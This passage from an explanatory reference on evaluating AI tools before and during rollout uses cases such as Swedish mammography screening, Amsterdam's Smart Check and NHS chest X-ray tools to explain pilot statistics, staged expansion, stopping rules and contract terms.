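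| February 2025 | 6.4 and 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 women | Using AI to find more cancers |
| January 2026 | 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women | Confidence that AI did not let many more cancers through |

If a programme that screens a million women a year in conditions like Sweden's had waited for the final results after seeing those of February 2025, it would have found about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening in that year (plausible range roughly 450 to 2,500). Its radiologists would also have done about 920,000 extra readings. The missed detections are a real loss but not a count of deaths, because many of those cancers would have been found later.

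According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI before the trial's final results appeared. That was reasonable, especially where radiologists were scarce. The 2023 results came from a randomised trial in the same national programme, and the trial was still running, so the regions would have learned if interval cancers had risen sharply.

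### What one country leaves open

The trial used one version of one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of its radiologists had more than five years' experience. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda, a radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, told Science Media Centre Spain that long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness are also unresolved.

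How many readings AI saves depends on how a country screens. Where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, there is no second reading to drop. AI might still help find extra cancers there, or the gain might be larger because one reader misses more cancers than two do, but the Swedish trial didn't test that.

Evidence from other countries suggests that it is easier to predict whether AI will help than how much. In Germany, Handler reports, radiologists who could choose whether to consult an AI system found more cancers without more false alarms. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) describes a British study in which a different system was found to have the potential to raise detection by 10.4%, compared with 29% in Sweden. A new country could reasonably expect some gain, but test the software on its own scanners before counting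 on 29%.

### What a small pilot cannot exclude

Suppose a pilot covers 300 cases and nobody comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of seeing 300 harmless cases in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

So a rate of 1% is still just plausible, and at that rate a rollout to a million people would seriously harm 10,000 of them. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of harmless cases to get the highest plausible rate:

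| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Harmed in a million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits. The pilot can't rule out 10,000 victims, but it gives no reason to expect them, and the true rate may well be zero. The limits hold only if someone would have noticed every harm. If staff notice only half, 300 apparently harmless cases are compatible with a rate of 2%.

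Many harms also happen without AI, which makes it harder to detect the ones AI causes. Suppose 1% of patients normally suffer a certain complication and a tool doubles that to 2%. In a pilot with 300 patients, the expected number of complications would rise from three to six, but about 15% of the time there would be three or fewer, and the tool would look harmless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

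Even the Swedish trial does not rule out some harm. At the top of its range, interval cancers would rise by 18%, or about 320 more for every million women. Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefits, and here the benefit of finding extra cancers at screening probably outweighs the harm.

### Repeating small trials

If a model would be replaced before a large trial finished, an organisation can run a series of small trials instead. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, using a study of Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE exams that English pupils take at about 16. Software randomly assigned pupils to spend half an hour a week for four weeks either on Medly or on revision of their own choice. The Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 on a test afterwards, compared with 11.39 for the others, an effect of 0.33 standard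 deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

Four weeks fits easily into a school term, so teachers could repeat the trial whenever the product changed. Comparing pupils with classmates who were also revising is fairer than comparing them with pupils who did nothing. But the result is less certain than its interval suggests:

- Of the 929 pupils who started, 30.7% didn't take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group. If Medly did nothing for those who left, the average effect on everyone would be about 0.23.
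- The test was not a standard exam. AI marked it, and the pupils' own teachers checked the marks.
- Medly paid for the study and provided access to schools that were already using it.
- Only six of the 39 teacher-run trials returned a survey about how lessons had gone.

Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and want others to repeat it. Repeating a trial reduces error from chance but not from bias. A trial with 100 pupils can measure an effect only to within about 0.4 standard deviations, while nine such trials together can measure the average to within about 0.13. But if all nine lose a third of their pupils and use a test close to the product's own exercises, they could produce very similar results that are all wrong. Four-week trials also can't show whether pupils do better in exams a year later, however many a school runs.

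### Which findings survive a new version

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a trial and treating the result as evidence only about that configuration. This is a sound rule for reporting, but a buyer who applied it strictly would have to discard all evidence every time the model was updated. Harrison and colleagues suggest a more useful distinction, based on how quickly different aspects of a tool change. An AI tutor's underlying model may change quickly, but functions such as feedback and adaptive practice change more slowly, and the aim of getting pupils to recall facts and correct mistakes changes more slowly still.

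Findings about the workplace usually still hold when the model changes. If nurses write up their notes after the patient has left, a warning will come too late whichever model produces it. Findings about slow internet, how common a disease is, and whether a school can help the pupils a model flags also usually hold. Findings about the model's own behaviour, such as its error rate, the best alarm threshold and the kinds of mistakes it makes, need retesting. A finding that the tool improves outcomes falls in between. It is more likely to hold if the new version does the same job at least as accurately and staff use it in the same way.

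A buyer can check this cheaply by keeping a set of cases with known answers and running both the old and new versions on them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing models on the same cases and running each case several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently. Suppose the old version gets 25 of 500 cases wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, including ten that the old version got right. The new version is better overall, but staff haven't learned to look for those ten mistakes, so someone should read them all before the switch.

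Evidence about rare harms is the hardest to carry over from an old version to a new one. After 3,000 cases without harm, the old version's highest plausible rate of harm was 0.1%. The count of harmless cases starts again at zero for the new version, unless there is good reason to think it fails in the same ways.

### A decision table

Each of the three positions suits some decisions. Learning from use makes sense when mistakes are minor, obvious and easy to undo. Trials of outcomes matter most when mistakes are serious, hard to notice or hard to undo, and local testing matters most when the new sites differ from the old ones. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise proposes matching the type of study to the type of tool.

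The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. A decision-maker answers the question in each row. The minimum evidence required is everything marked in the rows where the answer is yes.

| Question about the rollout | Local silent run | Several unlike sites | Comparison group | Real outcome | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: could one error seriously harm someone? | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
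| Reversibility: would the harm be hard to undo? | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Noticing: could errors go unnoticed for long? | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance: do the new sites, users or cases differ from the pilot's in ways that could matter? | Yes | Yes | | | |

A tool whose errors could cause severe or permanent harm needs a silent run, which finds errors before they can hurt anyone. For a tool that writes, the equivalent is for experienced staff to mark its drafts before anyone sends one. For an AI tutor, whose next message depends on the pupil's reply, an adult approves every message for a period. If a tool's errors are hidden, it needs a comparison group, because the errors may show up only as a higher rate of bad outcomes. It also needs independent evaluators, because a vendor has little reason to look for hidden errors.

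Here is the table applied to four invented rollouts:

| Rollout | Severe? | Hard to undo? | Hard to notice? | Distant? | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: software that passes chest X-rays as normal with no radiologist, going from one hospital to 12 with other scanners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Finance: a model that blocks suspicious card payments, going from young city customers to everyone; one call lifts a block | No | No | No | Yes | Silent run; several unlike groups of customers |
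| Education: an AI maths tutor for optional homework, going from two classes to the rest of the same year group | No | No | Yes | No | Comparison group; real outcome; independent evaluators |
| Public administration: a tool that sends incoming letters to the right team, going to similar benefits offices; staff pass on misdirected letters the same day | No | No | No | No | None of the five; a pilot that counts misdirected letters |

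The hospital case needs the most evidence because a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months, by which time treatment is less likely to work. The school's need for evidence is easy to underestimate because nobody gets hurt, but pupils can enjoy an AI tutor and learn less than they would have from a worksheet, and no one would notice without a comparison. The school could give the tutor to a random half of its classes for a term, then have a teacher from another school mark a test that the vendor didn't write.

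The answers depend on both the tool and how an organisation uses it. If the benefits agency later let its sorting tool decide which letters need no reply, someone could lose their income because nobody read their appeal. Such errors would be severe and hard to notice, so the agency would need all the evidence in both rows.

Yes or no is a crude answer to some of these questions, and people who want a rollout will be tempted to answer no, so someone outside the project should fill in the table, ideally with help from a person the errors would affect. The table also doesn't show how large a study should be, which depends on how rare the harm is and how much of it would be acceptable.

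An organisation that can't gather enough evidence can change the rollout so that it needs less. The hospital group could have a radiologist read every X-ray and use the software only to decide which ones to read first. If the software missed a tumour, the X-ray would wait a few hours longer for a radiologist, but the patient wouldn't be sent home without one having read it. The group would still need a silent run and results from several different kinds of hospital, because the scanners differ, but it could reasonably go ahead without a trial measuring the effect on patients' health.

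## Expanding in stages, with rules for stopping

An organisation can keep gathering evidence during a rollout by starting some sites before others and comparing them. Switching the system on everywhere on the same day rules out that comparison and exposes every site to any serious fault at once.

The first stage should be small and varied. Suppose an agency plans to introduce a drafting tool in 80 benefits offices. It would learn more by starting with a large city office, a short-staffed rural one and one that still keeps paper files than with three offices like the pilot's. If the tool fails at the office with paper files, the 77 offices still waiting for it are working as before, and the agency knows that those with paper files need a different plan.

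### Start dates set by lot

In a stepped-wedge design, every site eventually gets the system, but at a randomly assigned time. The name comes from the staircase shape that the start dates make on a chart.

Suppose an agency has eight offices, four well staffed and four short-staffed. It picks one of each kind at random to start using the tool in the second quarter, another pair to start in the third, and so on. The table shows the percentage of claims each pair settles on time, with quarters using the tool in bold. Hiring raises this percentage by 2 points a quarter in all the offices. The tool adds 3 points.

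| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70 | **75** | **77** | **79** | **81** |
| Second pair | 70 | 72 | **77** | **79** | **81** |
| Third pair | 70 | 72 | 74 | **79** | **81** |
| Fourth pair | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | **81** |

Comparing offices within the same quarter shows that the tool adds 3 points in quarters 2, 3 and 4. The bold figures average 7 points more than the others (79 versus 72), but most of that gap exists because the bold figures come later, when every office has more staff. Real results are noisier, so analysts usually fit a statistical model that estimates the trend and the tool's effect together.

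Without the lottery, keen offices would go first, as keen electricity companies did with Opower. The design also suits an organisation that can install a system at only a few sites at a time, or that has promised it to everyone.

Staged expansion has weaknesses. Staff at waiting offices may borrow the tool or copy the new way of working. If the benefit grows with practice or fades as the novelty wears off, the analysis gets harder, because the first pair of offices has always had more practice than the others. By quarter 5, no waiting offices are left for comparison. An agency can keep a comparison for longer by delaying the last group, or by continuing to send a small random share of claims through the old process, if doing so harms nobody.

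### Conditions in writing

Before the first site starts, the organisation should write down what would make it go on to more sites, pause or withdraw. During a pause, current sites carry on but no new ones start. After a withdrawal, every site returns to the old process. The agency with the drafting tool might choose these conditions:

| Measure at each stage | Go on | Pause | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
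| Wrong letters among 500 checked | 12 or fewer | 13 to 16 | 17 or more |
| Letters wrongly saying that a benefit has stopped | None | One | Two or more |
| Minutes saved per letter, compared with waiting offices | 3 or more | Fewer than 3 | Still fewer than 3 after another three months |

The decision to continue should depend on the worst result, so a tool that saves five minutes per letter must still be withdrawn if 17 letters are wrong. Someone whose career doesn't depend on the project should apply the rules, with enough time between stages to review the results of one before the next begins.

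### How many errors should stop a stage

The 17 in the table allows for chance. Suppose the agency tolerates an error rate of 2%. A tool with exactly that rate would make about 10 errors in a stage of 500 cases, but chance will often produce a few more. If the agency stopped at 11, it would halt this acceptable tool about 42% of the time.

If each case has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* cases is:

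(number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for every *k* from 17 to 500 gives the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of stopping a tool whose error rate is right at the 2% limit. The spreadsheet formula is 1 − BINOM.DIST(16, 500, 0.02, TRUE), and the result is about 3%. Replacing 0.02 with 0.04 gives the chance of catching a tool whose error rate is double the limit, about 78%.

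Larger stages do better:

| Cases checked | Errors expected at 2% | Stop at | False alarm | Catches a true rate of 3% | Catches a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 9 | 2% | 15% | 41% |
| 500 | 10 | 17 | 3% | 33% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 | 3% | 60% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 53 | 3% | 84% | Over 99% |

A stage of 500 cases is reasonable if only a doubling of the rate would matter. If a rise from 2% to 3% would matter too, the agency needs about 2,000 cases, because a stage of 500 would miss that rise two times in three.

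The agency can also improve the rule by adding the middle band shown in the table of conditions. If it finds 13 to 16 errors, it pauses and checks 500 more cases. A tool with double the tolerated error rate then has a 4% chance of going straight to the next stage, compared with 22% under the simple rule. But the agency will also pause 18% of the time when the tool is acceptable.

The agency can stop as soon as the 17th error appears, even at case 300 of a stage, without raising the false-alarm rate, because the count can't go down again. But the chance of a false alarm grows with each stage. Over four stages of 500 cases, an acceptable tool has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule at least once, so the agency should respond to a stop by first looking for a cause.

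Errors that checkers miss don't count towards the 17. A pass also doesn't prove that the rate is 2%, since a stage with 16 errors is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped its AI system Smart Check after a live pilot, even though it had prepared more carefully than most cities do. The system scored new welfare applications and selected which ones to investigate, a choice caseworkers normally made. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real mistakes in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

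Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first ran its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Its developers changed the weights of past cases in the training data until that gap had nearly disappeared. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the model, then described it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

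The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

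The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on the research website openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse is right, neither verdict on whether the model beat caseworkers is reliable. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have given a fair test.

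The evidence on bias can reasonably be called inconclusive. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would be about 18 people, which could plausibly be due to chance. The excess investigations were a simpler problem. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess investigations, but not the bias.

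The alderman stopped because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. No pilot can provide that certainty, so that condition would stop any system. Stopping also meant relying again on caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A better condition would have required the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, with gaps between groups no larger than theirs. By the journalists' figures, Smart Check didn't flag fewer people, so stopping was still sensible.

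### A tool that stopped improving

Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine, an American health system, shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry, the hospital database of cancer cases, after the tool's accuracy peaked near 80%.

Whether 80% is enough depends on how long it takes to find the other 20%. If staff must check every record because nobody knows which ones are wrong, and then redo a fifth from scratch, the tool saves time only if checking a record takes less than 80% as long as compiling it by hand. Registry staff who have to reread the whole patient file to check an entry might save almost no time.

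A plateau like this is hard to act on without a deadline, because the next version might be the one that works. The rule "we stop if accuracy is below 95% in June" is much easier to apply than "we continue while there is progress".

### What installation took in England

Even a good plan for expanding in stages can fall far behind schedule. In 2023 England's health service put £21 million into the AI Diagnostic Fund, which paid for tools that read chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the programme based on 51 interviews and observations of 57 meetings and other activities.

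| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Trusts using the tools | | 24 of 66 by November 2024; 43 by June 2025 |

Most of the delay had little to do with the AI. Groups of trusts chose a tool together, but their computer systems differed, so engineers often had to connect it separately at each trust. Each trust also had its own safety and data protection forms, and many would not accept another trust's. Losing bidders challenged procurement decisions. Sites with a dedicated project manager moved faster than those where clinical staff did the work on top of their usual jobs.

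Delays like these can spoil a lottery for start dates. If trusts with old computers start late, the sites that start early are no longer a random group. Evaluators should compare sites by the dates they drew, whether or not the system was running by then. This understates the benefit but keeps the comparison fair.

The programme sensibly made baseline figures a condition of funding, but seven of the ten networks in the study struggled to supply data quickly. Eight of 11 networks had submitted any by the time of *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The second phase of the evaluation, described in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), found that many trusts were still poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, and that the programme seemingly hadn't taken this into account when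 choosing sites. After the tools arrived, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and nobody was sure why. Overall costs were slightly lower than before the tools, but the gain in health was negligible.

A randomised trial at five trusts suggests a likely reason. Many hospitals used the AI to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that prioritisation cut the typical wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, across 93,326 X-rays. But the typical time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could explain. Patients still had to wait for scans and appointments. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals shouldn't use AI to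 reorder the queue for X-rays requested by family doctors.

The same tools might still be useful as a second reader. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. Experts who reviewed those X-rays found something that needed action in 24% of them. A programme with written conditions could have dropped the other use and kept testing this one.

### Watching the system after launch

Some errors take months to appear. In the X-ray trial, when both the AI and the radiologist initially missed a cancer, the typical patient waited 177 days for a diagnosis. A hospital that reviewed its results after three months would count fewer than half of those misses. Hospitals should follow each group of patients for the same length of time before comparing them. In the meantime, they should watch for signs that appear sooner, such as disagreements between the AI and radiologists.

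Other outcomes are never reported. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model built into an American hospital's patient records. Staff could click a thumbs up or thumbs down, but did so for only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses responded far more often than resident doctors, who were frequent users. Such feedback doesn't show how often the model fails people who don't respond. Having an experienced clinician review 100 randomly chosen answers a month would be slower but much more informative.

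The system's own alerts can also change the outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alarms and 50 of the patients would have developed sepsis. If prompt treatment prevents 20 of those cases, the records will show only 30 correct alarms, and PPV will seem to have dropped from 50% to 30%. Retraining on those records would make things worse, because the model would learn that patients like those 20 are safe. A silent run at sites that haven't started yet is a better check, because it shows what happens without the alerts.

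When the vendor changes the model, the organisation should treat the new version as a new stage, starting at a few sites and counting errors from zero. Before then, it should run some test cases twice to check that the same input gives the same result, even if the system isn't a language model. The Dutch town of Nissewaard dropped a supplier's welfare-fraud algorithm after an outside reviewer found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a government answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

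Compliance logs already exist, but they are a poor substitute for this work. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to show why. American companies must report certain crashes, but the reports don't include miles driven, and a company whose cars cover more miles will have more crashes to report. Companies also differ in how much they find out about their crashes, and the operator usually holds the best data on its own performance.

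An office's incident log is good for finding faults that need fixing, but comparing sites or versions also requires a count of all cases, one definition of an error and equally careful checking. Suppose one office records 12 incidents with an AI tool in 12,000 claims, and another records four in 1,000. The first office has more incidents, but its rate is a quarter as high. The second office may also just be better at noticing mistakes.

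### Pressures to carry on

Money already spent is a bad reason to continue a failing project. Smart Check's €500,000 was gone whatever the city decided, so the city had to judge whether the further 12 months the team wanted would be worth their cost. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year. If another year had cost €200,000, even a one in ten chance of those savings would have covered it. The financial case for continuing was still weak, because investigations had risen during the pilot. The stronger argument for stopping was the risk to applicants, who faced demands for bank statements and even home visits.

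A pilot can also continue because nobody has to decide whether it should. A Dutch member of parliament asked in a written question why Rotterdam's welfare-fraud project still counted as a pilot after four years of growing use (Tweede Kamer, 2021). An end date would force a decision, because the system would then switch off unless someone approved it again.

Publicity makes stopping harder still, because a minister who has called a tool proven will find it awkward to withdraw it. In June 2026, three months after the X-ray trial, ministers announced £20 million to extend the chest tools to every trust in England by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven". It cites early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". As worded,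 the two figures may not cover comparable cases, and the trial had already found that this step wasn't holding up diagnosis. The money may still be well spent if trusts use the tools as a second reader or speed up the later steps.

A buyer has most influence over the contract before signing it, and can use it to make stopping cheaper:

| Pressure | Contract term that helps |
|---|---|
| The buyer has already paid for every site | Payment stage by stage, with no minimum number of sites |
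| Leaving early means a penalty | A right to leave without penalty if the system meets a written stopping condition |
| The vendor holds the evidence | Access to every score and output, and permission for outsiders to test the system and publish the results |
| An update changes the system in the middle of a stage | A right to stay on the old version until the new one has passed its tests |
| The vendor wants a success story | No announcements about results before the evaluation is complete |
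| The old process has gone | Help with returning to it, and a copy of all the data in a usable format |

Being able to return to the old process matters even when the system works well. One supplier in the English programme went bankrupt, and the hospital trust using its tool had to stop. A site can switch back the same day if it has kept its old process working and still has enough people who know how to run it.
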